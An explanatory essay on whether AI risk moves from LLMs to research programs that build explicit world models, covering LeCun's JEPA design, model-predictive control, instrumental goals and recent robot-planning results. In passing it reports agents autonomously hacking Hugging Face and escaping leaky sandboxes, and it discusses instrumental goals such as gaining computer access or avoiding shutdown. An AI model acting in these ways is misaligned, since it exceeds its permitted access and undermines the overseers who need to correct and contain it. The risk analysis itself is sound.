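# Does AI risk move to research programs that build explicit world models?

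## What is the missing-world-model objection, and what would follow if it were right?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text. They then tune it with feedback and reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all run on LLMs. Companies now also use LLMs as agents, which are systems that take an action towards a goal, observe the result and then act again. An LLM agent may repair software or manage a small shop with little human help. Much of the fear about AI is that such agents could develop dangerous agency, which is the competent pursuit of a goal over many steps and in varied settings, in a way that could cause large harm and resist correction.

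Some well-known researchers hold that LLMs will never get that far. They argue that an agent must know what its actions would do, and that a network that learned from text cannot know this because it has no model of how the world responds. This is the missing-world-model objection, and its most prominent advocates are Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, then left to found a company called AMI (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has written about the limits of neural networks since the 1990s.

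AMI exists to build the world models that LeCun finds missing in LLMs, and it has competitors. If an agent needs a world model to be dangerous, the objection is less reassuring than it sounds, because the danger may arise in these programs instead. That inference is the relocation claim, and it needs much more support than the objection provides.

### World models, explicit and implicit

A world model is a component that predicts how the state of an environment will change. In the strict sense, which LeCun uses, it predicts how the state will change as a result of an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that, in an April 2026 lecture, he described a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. He added that such a system makes planning possible.

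A car's satellite navigation contains a small world model. The state is the car's position, the action is a turn, and the stored road map determines where the turn leads. This world model is explicit, meaning that it is built as a separate, identifiable part that other parts of the system can query. A programmer can delete a closed bridge from the map, and every route the software plans afterwards will avoid the bridge.

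A neural network trained to continue millions of written driving directions may direct drivers very well. But whatever it has learned about the city is spread through its connections and mixed with everything else, so nobody can open it and delete a bridge. Such knowledge, picked up while training for another task, is an implicit world model. Good directions do not prove that the model is sound, and the evidence on implicit models is mixed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes roughly this experiment on New York City, in which a network with near-flawless directions had an internal picture of the city full of impossible routes. An earlier network, which had seen only lists of moves from the board game Othello, did form a usable picture of the board.

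Marcus uses the term differently. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. His examples are a database of people and their addresses, and the list of objects that a video game tracks. He doubts that a function from states and actions to next states is enough for general intelligence, although he allows that a broad reading of "state" might cover both ideas.

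This distinction affects where someone who accepts the objection should expect danger. AMI is building LeCun's kind of model, so someone persuaded by Marcus has no special reason to think that AMI's systems will contain what LLMs lack. That person would do better to watch neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and data structures.

### The objection at full strength

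To pursue a goal through many steps, an agent must choose between actions, which it can sensibly do only by predicting what each would lead to. An agent that cannot do this can only repeat what people did in cases that look similar, and it will go wrong when the case is new. Training on text does not teach this skill, because it rewards the network for continuing what somebody wrote, not for predicting the effects of its own possible actions. LeCun states the conclusion without qualification in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company, where he says that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

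LeCun also argues that reasoning is a kind of search. A person planning a trip to Paris imagines different possibilities, settles the main stages and then refines them. In LeCun's view, an LLM has no model to search through and simply produces the next token (a word or piece of a word). He regards the intermediate steps that LLMs write out before answering as a very inefficient substitute for searching a model.

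LeCun also argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through vision alone as the largest LLMs take in from text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, so the two eyes have delivered something like 10¹⁴ bytes. The text used to train a modern LLM is about the same size, and a person would need some 400,000 years to read it.

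It is unclear how much this calculation proves, because two sources with the same number of bytes can hold different amounts of information about cause and effect. LeCun's own research gives another reason for caution. He points out to Gamble that if you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict the exact direction or every pixel of the next video frame. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of pixels or words, and discards the unpredictable detail. This implies that a large part of those 10¹⁴ bytes is detail that a good learner discards. The comparison does show that text is a narrow channel, but not that text cannot convey the consequences of actions.

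Marcus argues mainly from LLMs' failures, and his favourite example is chess. The rules are fixed and widely available, and the training data include a huge number of games. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained why, but it then made that jump in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got illegal moves from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, after as few as four moves. Marcus argues that LLMs handle the opening well because so many recorded games begin the same way, but get lost in the middle of the game, when no recorded position matches and only a representation of the board would help. This is a persuasive diagnosis of those models, but they date from mid-2025, and the objection depends on the much stronger claim that no later LLM will learn to keep track of the board.

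The objection has two limits, even as its advocates present it. The first is that LeCun exempts coding and mathematics. He tells Gamble that LLMs work well in those fields because reasoning there more or less consists of manipulating symbols. These exceptions matter for the question of danger, though LeCun treats them as narrow, because a hostile agent could do much of its work by writing code. It could break into systems, copy itself or build better AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If the exemption stands, the objection is a weaker reason to discount risk on computer networks than in physical settings such as kitchens and factories.

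The exemption also shows a gap in the argument about training. Developers now train LLMs at length on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must run or a proof that must hold. Transformer credits this practice with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. In this training, the network acts and learns from the result. A defender of the objection can rightly reply that most of life offers no automatic check, but that is an argument about how far the method will spread, and it no longer follows from the nature of text prediction.

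The objection is also limited because it concerns only dangerous agency. Neither LeCun nor Marcus infers that LLM agents are harmless. LeCun said at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". Marcus goes much further. After reports of a serious incident with Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) compared such agents to a car with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. The comparison is good because a car with bad brakes can kill people without pursuing any goal. An agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions may well delete a company's records or misidentify a military target, but if the objection is right, it cannot carry out a long plan against people who are trying to stop it.

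### From the objection to the relocation claim

Written out as an argument, the relocation claim has five steps:

1. Dangerous agency needs a world model.
2. LLMs lack a world model and will not acquire one.
3. Certain research programs are building one.
4. Those programs will succeed.
5. The resulting systems will pursue goals in a dangerous way.

The missing-world-model objection consists of steps 1 and 2. Together they imply that LLMs will not become dangerous agents, but they don't cover what AMI or Google will achieve or how the resulting product would behave.

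Even those two steps may not fit together, because "world model" may mean something different in each. It is hard to deny that a dangerous agent needs some knowledge, in whatever form, of what its actions do. But if any such knowledge counts as a world model, an implicit model is enough, and whether LLMs lack one is an open empirical question. Marcus's strongest evidence that they do is that nobody can point to where an LLM stores its facts about a given person, which shows at most that LLMs have no explicit model. If only explicit models count, it is not obvious that dangerous agency needs one. Humans plan wars, and Transformer describes whatever world model they have as spread across several regions of the brain. A defender of the objection therefore has to use one meaning throughout, and show either that LLMs lack even an implicit model or that dangerous agency requires an explicit one.

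A similar confusion arises between LLMs and the systems built around them. An LLM on its own has no database and no board, but developers routinely connect LLMs to software that runs programs, stores records and repeats a procedure until a test succeeds. In a 2026 conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, Marcus calls this surrounding software symbolic AI and names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the most impressive system he has seen. He takes this as vindication, perhaps rightly. It also gives anyone worried about agents a reason to ask what the whole system can do, not only the network inside it.

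Even if steps 1 and 2 are true, it doesn't follow that a system with a world model is dangerous. A world model could be necessary for danger without being sufficient. A car's satellite navigation may have a perfect map, but it plans no route until somebody types in a destination. LeCun's own blueprint, as described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, has six modules. The world model is separate from the cost module, which scores predicted outcomes, and the actor module, which proposes actions.

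The point can be put in terms of probability. Let W stand for a system's having an adequate world model and D for its becoming a dangerous agent. If D never occurs without W, then

P(D) = P(W) × P(D | W),

where P(D | W) is the chance that a system becomes dangerous given that it has the model. The objection, if right, makes P(W) close to zero for LLMs, and so P(D) as well. For AMI's future systems P(W) may be high. But the objection leaves P(D | W) entirely open, and a person who puts it at one in a thousand and a person who puts it at nine in ten can both accept every word that LeCun says about LLMs.

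Of the remaining steps, only step 3, that some programs are building world models, is already established. AMI has raised over $1 billion. World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised another $1 billion in 2026, and Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Tesla all have their own projects. It is less clear that these programs will succeed. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to a small, early OpenAI language model. LeCun himself said at Brown that within five years we might, at the very best, be convinced that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Someone might be certain of the objection, give these programs an even chance of success, and think that if they succeed, there is an even chance the resulting agents would be dangerous. That person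 should give the relocation claim a probability of one in four. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that someone can be certain of the objection to LLMs and still doubt that the risk will move to their successors.

### What people conclude from it

People who accept the objection draw at least four different conclusions about risk, and every one of them depends on some further premise.

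One possible conclusion from the claim that LLMs lack world models is that AI risk vanishes. That follows only if nobody ever builds a capable agent with a world model, or if such agents turn out to be safe. LeCun's business plan depends on world models succeeding, so he can hardly rely on the first condition and needs the second. AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe", and The Decoder reports that, in a debate with Adam Brown, LeCun said the alignment of future machines will depend on how people define their goals and guardrails. Whether such agents will be safe is an engineering question, and the weakness of LLMs is not evidence that they will be.

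A more modest conclusion is that the risk is only delayed. If LLMs are a dead end, the years and money spent on them bring dangerous agents no closer, and the risk starts to grow only when the alternative begins to work. The delay is more reassuring if the alternative takes a long time and people use that time to prepare.

The relocation claim is that the risk moves to other developers. That would matter a great deal for governance, because attention now falls on a few companies with enormous data centres. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the successor to LLMs will need very little computing power, and that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors will probably be able to train a superintelligence. He adds that researchers trying to replace LLMs can present themselves as allies of campaigns against LLMs, although he considers their work the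 most dangerous of all.

Finally, the risk may be spread across both lines of work, which seems the most natural reading of how the industry is organised. Google DeepMind trains leading LLMs and also builds Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds for AI agents. Meta and Microsoft also work on both LLMs and world models. If one of these companies combined an LLM with a learned simulator, the risk would only have moved between teams at the same company. LLM agents might also help discover whatever replaces them. Byrnes thinks they will be useful tools in that search and little more, but he isn't sure this matters, because the danger he cares about begins after the discovery.

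### Who holds which position

LeCun accepts the objection and is building the alternative, but he told Fortune that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 1 October 2026). The headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article it refers to recent incidents with rogue agents, including the one involving Hugging Face. He blames people for these incidents, saying that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

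Eleven days later he gave further reasons in Seoul. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction because present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and progress comes gradually, field by field. Only the second reason would also apply to the systems he hopes to build, so his case depends more on gradual progress than on the missing-world-model objection.

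Marcus holds his own version of the objection, but he worries about dangers other than AI takeover. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He told Greene that the problem is power more than intelligence, because people are handing important decisions to unreliable systems, and that the result he fears most is accidental nuclear war.

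Byrnes agrees with LeCun that LLMs will fall short but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has, which is not quite the same as lacking a world model. He expects someone to find this core eventually, probably in 5 to 25 years. He also expects the systems built on it to be far more capable than LLMs and, because of how their motives would form, much harder to align with human interests.

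Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who heads Convergent Research, shares some of that fear but doesn't dismiss LLMs. He told Transformer that LLMs start out with something close to ordinary human values because they learn from human writing, and that AI modelled on the brain "might be pretty dangerous". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, which puts him between those who think LLMs are enough and those who don't.

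Other people expect LLMs to get there first. Byrnes estimates that they make up more than 95% of those who work on AI alignment, safety and governance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post that Marcus quotes as evidence of what people at the leading AI companies believe. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also warns of danger on that timescale. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his concern about machines with preservation goals of their own. For anyone who expects LLMs to get there first, a world-model program may add to the danger or speed it up, but the danger could arise without one.

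## What must be added to a world model before it pursues goals?

The missing-world-model objection leaves open how likely a system is to become a dangerous agent once it has a world model. Prediction alone does not make it one. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, uses the state of the whole atmosphere to predict hundreds of variables one step ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, classes GraphCast as a simulator but not an agent, because it selects no interventions. Even if its forecasts were perfect, it would not act to change the weather.

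GraphCast may be an easy case because it has no input for actions. In LeCun and Manyika's conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun calls models of this kind unconditional. World models in his strict sense are conditional, since they also take an action as input, but they still only predict. If a robot is about to open its hand and drop a glass on a tiled floor, the model predicts broken glass whether or not the user wants it broken.

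*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and notes that one model can serve many planners. The paper keeps the model and planner separate partly so that, when an agent fails, engineers can tell whether it predicted wrongly or pursued the wrong goal.

LeCun tells Manyika that anyone with a world model can specify a target state and use an optimisation procedure to find the interventions that lead to it. So before a world model pursues goals, someone or something must supply the target and run the optimisation.

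### LeCun's six modules

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) assigns these jobs to separate parts of one agent. The paper proposes a design and does not report a working system. Suppose the agent is a household robot that has to move a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room.

The perception module turns the robot's sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world, keeping what matters for the task. The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the states that a proposed series of actions would produce. It may return several plausible futures, because the bottle may slip. The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs. When the bottle moves, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms have to change. These three modules are passive, in that none of them ranks a bottle on the dining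 table above a broken one.

The cost module does the ranking. It reduces any state, observed or predicted, to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. The number has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of basic drives that engineers fix in advance and training cannot change. For a robot, these drives might include avoiding overloads and keeping the battery charged, but LeCun also suggests curiosity, the company of humans, and having an influence on the state of the world. TC is the trainable critic, which learns to predict intrinsic costs further ahead. It retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost the agent incurred some time later, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its own estimate. With a good critic, the robot can predict that a nearly flat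 battery will be a problem without simulating the whole afternoon.

The actor proposes sequences of actions, passes them to the world model and searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. It then sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The actor does the searching, but without the cost module it has no basis for choosing one plan over another. If that module gave every state the same score, every plan would tie. The cost module therefore determines what the system tries to bring about, and LeCun describes it as the driver of behaviour.

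The configurator prepares the other modules for the current task. It sets the weights on the different cost terms, so it largely determines what the robot pursues at any moment. It is the least finished part of the design. In February 2022, Meta AI listed the training of both the critic and the configurator as undefined. Four months later, LeCun had a scheme for training the critic, but he left open how a configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

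Engineers could avoid objectives by programming each behaviour directly, or by training the robot to copy an expert. LeCun prefers an objective because it takes less engineering than programming every behaviour and lets the robot cope better with surprises. If the usual door is locked, the search can find another way to the dining room. This flexibility makes goal pursuit useful but also worrying, because the same search might find a way round a person who is blocking the door on purpose.

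Some researchers propose building only the passive parts of a system. LeCun's paper gives a reason to doubt that engineers can fully separate building these parts from choosing goals. He lists five ways a system can gather information, from watching video to acting on the world and observing the result, and he considers how much a system can learn without acting an open question. If learning a good world model requires the system to run its own experiments, developers have to give it some drive to explore, so training the predictor already involves an agent with an objective. They may be able to avoid this by training on recordings of other agents, such as robots under human control, a method LeCun also lists.

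### Model-predictive control

The planning procedure is easier to follow with a little notation. Let hₜ be the history of everything the agent has observed and done up to time t. An encoder e compresses that history into an internal state:

zₜ = e(hₜ).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, start from the history because sensors rarely show the whole state of the world. Their general formula predicts a range of possible next states, along with rewards and safety costs. In the simplest case the model makes one prediction,

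zₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the action and P stands for the predictor, not for a probability. Starting from z₀, repeated use of P turns any sequence of n actions into n predicted states. The planner chooses the sequence that minimises

C(z₁) + C(z₂) + … + C(zₙ).

Knowledge of how the world works enters this calculation through P, and the goal enters through C.

Model-predictive control applies the calculation in a world that never quite follows the predictions. LeCun traces the idea to engineers in the 1950s, and says that his version differs from the classical one in that the agent learns its world model and cost function. In LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, he calls his planning scheme identical to model-predictive control. The procedure runs as follows:

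1. Encode the latest observations as the current state.
2. Propose a sequence of n actions.
3. Run the world model forward to predict the state after each action.
4. Add up the costs of the predicted states.
5. Change the sequence so as to lower the total, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search finds nothing better.
6. Carry out the first action only.
7. Observe what actually happened, store it in memory and begin again.

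In step 5, if P and C are smooth, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total, then adjust all the actions at once to lower it. If the actions are separate options, such as moves in a game, it needs tree search or a similar method. In step 6, the planner discards most of the plan it has just made, so each new plan starts from a fresh observation instead of an old prediction. This limits the damage that prediction errors can do.

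### A gripper on a rail

For example, suppose a robot gripper stands at cell 0 on a rail with numbered cells, and the goal is cell 3. Each action a moves it by −1, 0 or +1, and the planner looks three steps ahead. The world model predicts the next cell from the current cell z as P(z, a) = z + a, and the cost of a state is its distance from cell 3.

Three options at each of three steps give 27 sequences. Ten of them end to the left of cell 0, seven end at cell 0, six at cell 1 and three at cell 2. Only +1, +1, +1 ends at cell 3, where the final distance is zero. It also has the lowest summed cost, because the gripper passes through states at distances 2, 1 and 0, which total 3. The next lowest is +1, +1, 0, which totals 4, and standing still totals 9.

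The gripper carries out the first +1 and arrives at cell 1, and the planner runs again. Three sequences now end at the goal, and the quickest of them, +1, +1, 0, has the best sum. If the gripper had slipped and stayed at cell 0, the next observation would have shown this, and the planner would have chosen +1, +1, +1 again.

If the goal moves to cell −3, the cost of a state becomes its distance from −3, and the best plan becomes −1, −1, −1. The world model stays the same and works just as well for the new goal. An engineer who studied only P would learn everywhere the gripper can go, but not which cell it is heading for.

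A small addition to the example shows why the length of the horizon matters. The goal is again at cell 3, but there is now a locked gate between cells 2 and 3, and a switch at cell −1 that opens it. The gripper can go to cell 2 and wait there, at a cost of 2 for the first step and 1 for every step after that, or n + 1 over n steps. Or it can go back to the switch and then through the gate to the goal, at a total cost of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10, with no further cost once it arrives. With a horizon of up to eight steps, waiting has the lower total cost. At nine steps the two plans tie, and from ten steps on the planner first sends the gripper away from the goal to the switch.

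The switch enters the plan, even though it is not part of the cost function, because the world model includes it and the horizon is long enough to capture the detour's benefit. AI safety researchers call such an intermediate aim an instrumental goal, and much of the fear of dangerous agency concerns more serious instrumental goals, such as getting money, gaining access to computers, or avoiding being turned off.

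Real agents cannot list all their options as the gripper can. Even the gripper has 59,049 possible sequences over ten steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty. LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail. For the trip to Paris, the top level minimises the remaining distance and sets the subtask of getting to the airport. A lower level then works out how to get down to the street and into a taxi. Such hierarchical planning would make long plans feasible to compute, but in 2022 LeCun described it as largely unsolved.

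### Three uses of a world model

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model: planning with it (as in model-predictive control), training a policy on imagined experience, and evaluating other systems. Where to look for an agent's goals depends on which use is involved.

When an agent plans with its world model at run time, the cost function defines its goal. In Meta's robot system V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, a user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome matches it. The user can change the robot's goal by changing the picture, and the planner has no goal without one.

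In the second method, developers train a policy, which is a network that maps states directly to actions, on experience that the world model generates. Dreamer, a well-known family of agents trained this way, learns a compact model of its environment and then trains its policy (the actor) and a critic on imagined trajectories. The finished policy may never use the model again, though it can keep behaviors and biases learned from the imagined experience.

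For the gripper, such a policy might be a short table: move +1 at cells 0, 1 and 2, and stay put at cell 3. The goal is no longer written down anywhere. If an engineer deletes the world model or edits the old cost function, the gripper still goes to cell 3 until somebody retrains the policy.

Trained policies complicate both sides of the argument about where the risk lies. An inspector might find no explicit world model in a finished product whose abilities came from one. Such policies also make it more doubtful that dangerous agency needs an explicit model. The gripper's table is far too simple to settle that question for hard tasks, but it does show that a system can produce goal-directed behaviour without planning at run time.

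In his Harvard slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with model-predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. But his 2022 design also includes trained policies, because planning is slow and the agent's single world model can serve only one task at a time. He proposes training a policy to reproduce the planner's choices so that the agent can then act without planning. As the agent gained practice, more of its behaviour would come from trained policies and less from a cost function that an engineer could read.

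A world model can also evaluate other systems, by generating test situations or ranking their behaviour. In this role it takes no actions. The goals are those of the system being tested, and the testers decide what counts as success, so the main danger is a wrong evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive in a simulated city and then takes its safety test in the same simulation. If the simulation makes wet roads less slippery than they are, the car learns to drive too fast in the rain and still passes the test.

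Developers do combine these uses. A July 2026 post in World Labs' *Research & Insights* presents simulations of real scenes as a way to both train and evaluate robot policies. An evaluator can also become part of an agent without any change to the model. If another program proposes actions and software automatically carries out the one the evaluator ranks first, the combined system is a planner.

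In some systems, the goal shapes the world model during training rather than being added afterward. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns to predict only the rewards, position values and promising moves that its search uses. It does not reconstruct what it observes. Its model may therefore lack the facts needed to pursue a different goal.

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 uses the same network to generate video, predict the results of actions or choose actions, depending on how its operators configure it. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) defines a planner as a system that takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. That is a good definition, but Cosmos 3 meets it only in some configurations. It is therefore safer to classify a system by how people are using it than by its name.

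### A checklist for any program

The seven questions below apply to research demonstrations as well as products. Many harmless systems meet two or three of the conditions. Concern should rise when one system, or several working together, meets most of them.

1. Does it predict the results of actions? Realistic video is not enough. Chu and colleagues ask whether a change in the action produces a stable change in the predicted future, in the right direction.

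2. Does it have an objective? This may be a cost function, a reward, a picture of the goal or a written instruction. An objective that lasts from one task to the next deserves more attention than one that a user supplies each time.

3. Does a planner or a policy turn the predictions into choices? The answer is yes for a policy that learned in a simulator, even if the finished product no longer contains the simulator.

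4. How far ahead do its predictions remain usable? Small errors compound when a model builds each prediction on the last. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that PlaNet, an early system that planned from images, already treated this as a long-standing problem.

5. How broad is its domain? MuZero predicts, has an objective and searches many moves ahead, but its world is a game.

6. Does it go on learning in use? At the highest level in Chu and colleagues' scheme, a system traces its failures to their causes, revises its own model and tests the revision before relying on it. They find no comparable stage in LeCun's design, although his agent can adjust its world model when an action turns out differently from the prediction.

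7. What can it act on? A robot arm on a laboratory bench can do less harm than a fleet of vehicles or an agent with internet access and a company's passwords.

Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. LeCun expects designing and training world models to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades, and the hardest part is predicting accurately over long periods and in many domains. An objective and a means to act are much easier to add. Giving the gripper a new goal took one line, and a company that owns a capable world model can attach a standard planner and connect the result to motors or the internet. Writing an objective that reliably produces good behaviour is far harder, but a system can be dangerous without such an objective.

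## How close are joint-embedding predictive architectures to a general agent?

LeCun's candidate for the missing world model is the JEPA, his design for predicting abstract representations instead of pixels. As of December 2026, robot arms that plan with a JEPA can move a cup or open a drawer in a laboratory that does not appear in the training data, given only a picture of the desired result. This is planning with a learned, explicit world model, but it is far from a general agent. The arms' models learn from clips of about four seconds, and most of the planners do worse on more distant goals.

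### How a JEPA learns

In a JEPA, the encoder and the predictor are both neural networks. The encoder E turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a list of numbers zₜ called an embedding. The latent space is the space of all possible embeddings. The predictor P estimates the next embedding from the current embedding and the action aₜ, written ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ).

Training compares this estimate with the embedding of the frame that followed, usually by the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². It adjusts both networks to make this distance small across many recorded steps. Because the distance doesn't compare pixels, the encoder can leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

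A model that predicts pixels has a fixed target, but in a JEPA the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. If the encoder maps every frame to the same point and the predictor always outputs that point, the prediction error is zero but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse. No solution can have a lower error, so training needs something besides the prediction objective to prevent it.

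Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, prevent it with a stop-gradient. Their system first learns from ordinary video without any actions. Training hides patches of a clip, and the predictor has to fill in the embeddings of the missing parts. If x is the clip with patches removed, y is the full clip and Δ marks the gaps, the loss is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁,

which adds up absolute differences instead of squares. The symbol sg stands for the stop-gradient. It makes the training algorithm treat the target as a constant, so training can move the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction. Ē is a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first copy's weights, so the targets change only slowly. This works well in practice, but a constant embedding would still score zero. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*,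 add that theorists don't fully understand why it works, because the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective.

Maes and colleagues change the loss itself, so that a collapsed encoder scores badly:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Here Z is a batch of embeddings and λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the second term. SIGReg (Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer) measures how far the embeddings are from a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so the method projects all the embeddings onto each of 1,024 random directions and checks whether the projections follow a standard bell curve. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, the whole cloud has the right shape if its projections onto all directions do. Collapsed embeddings get a large penalty because they form a single spike in every direction. To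 lower the total loss, the encoder has to spread the frames out while keeping each one predictable from the last.

LeWorldModel has a much simpler loss than PLDM, the earlier JEPA world model that learned its encoder and predictor together from pixels. PLDM's loss has seven terms and six weights to tune, while LeWorldModel's has two terms and, in effect, one weight.

### What the encoder can leave out

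Embeddings can have the right overall shape and still lack information a planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which SIGReg prevents total collapse but the encoder still omits physical quantities that matter for prediction and planning.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case with DROID, a collection of videos of robot arms under human control. The room, lighting and objects change from one video to the next but stay much the same within each video. An encoder that records the room therefore makes most of the next embedding predictable. Predicting the arm's movements is harder because it requires knowing the actions. The encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the arm, and planning performance fell to zero.

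The researchers fixed this by adding a loss that required a small network to infer which action had occurred between two successive embeddings, which is impossible if the embeddings contain no information about the arm. V-JEPA 2 instead avoids the problem by freezing its encoder after the video stage, before the model learns anything about actions.

This failure weakens one of LeCun's main arguments for JEPA, which is that it discards unpredictable detail. The prediction loss does not distinguish irrelevant detail, such as the leaves in a forest, from something important that is hard to predict. In DROID, the encoder discarded the one object that the planner controls.

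### From internet video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is still the best-known test of the approach. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. This training alone gave the model some ability to anticipate events. On a benchmark of kitchen videos, its top five predictions of what the cook would do one second later included the right action about 40% of the time, compared with about 28% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell at longer intervals.

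They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID video. The clips included both failures and successes and had no rewards or task labels. The only other information was the position of the arm and gripper in each frame, from which the researchers calculated the actions. They call the resulting world model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

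The team tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. The planner scores each action by the distance between its predicted embedding and the embedding of the operator's goal picture, where lower is better. It samples 800 candidates, shifts its sampling towards the best of them and repeats this ten times, a procedure called the cross-entropy method.

The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%, with ten trials per object in each laboratory. Octo, an imitation-learning robot model that the team had also trained on DROID, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

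The team also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training it further on DROID. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, even with a tenth as many candidate actions to consider, and never completed the pick-and-place task. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC completed the task in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. It took 16 seconds per action, which is still slow for a movement of at most 13 centimetres. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting embeddings makes planning more practical than predicting pixels, but it is not conclusive. As far as the team knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, and later generators may do better.

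The success rates also depend on a lot of human help. For pick-and-place, the operator supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in its final position. The planner worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, looking only one action ahead. People therefore did the long-range planning, and the planner used the world model to choose the movements. People also tried different camera positions by hand until one worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

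The samples are also small. The arm succeeded in only 25% of trials when grasping the box was the whole task, but in 65% on the longer task that includes a grasp. The gap may be due to chance or to the extra pictures, but it is a reason not to rely much on any single percentage.

### A small, fast model

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, and walking from one room to another through a door. They gave it only recordings of actions and their results, without rewards, and chose goals 25 timesteps ahead.

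LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large frozen image encoder, and finished each plan in under a second. It is faster because it represents each frame with about 200 times fewer tokens. It beat DINO-WM at pushing a block and reaching a target but was slightly worse at the task with a cube.

Although the two rooms were the simplest task, the model did worst there relative to competing models. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg suits this task poorly because it spreads embeddings across many dimensions, while the walker's position has only two. Yet a linear readout could recover that position from the embeddings almost perfectly, so the fault probably lay in the predictions or the planning.

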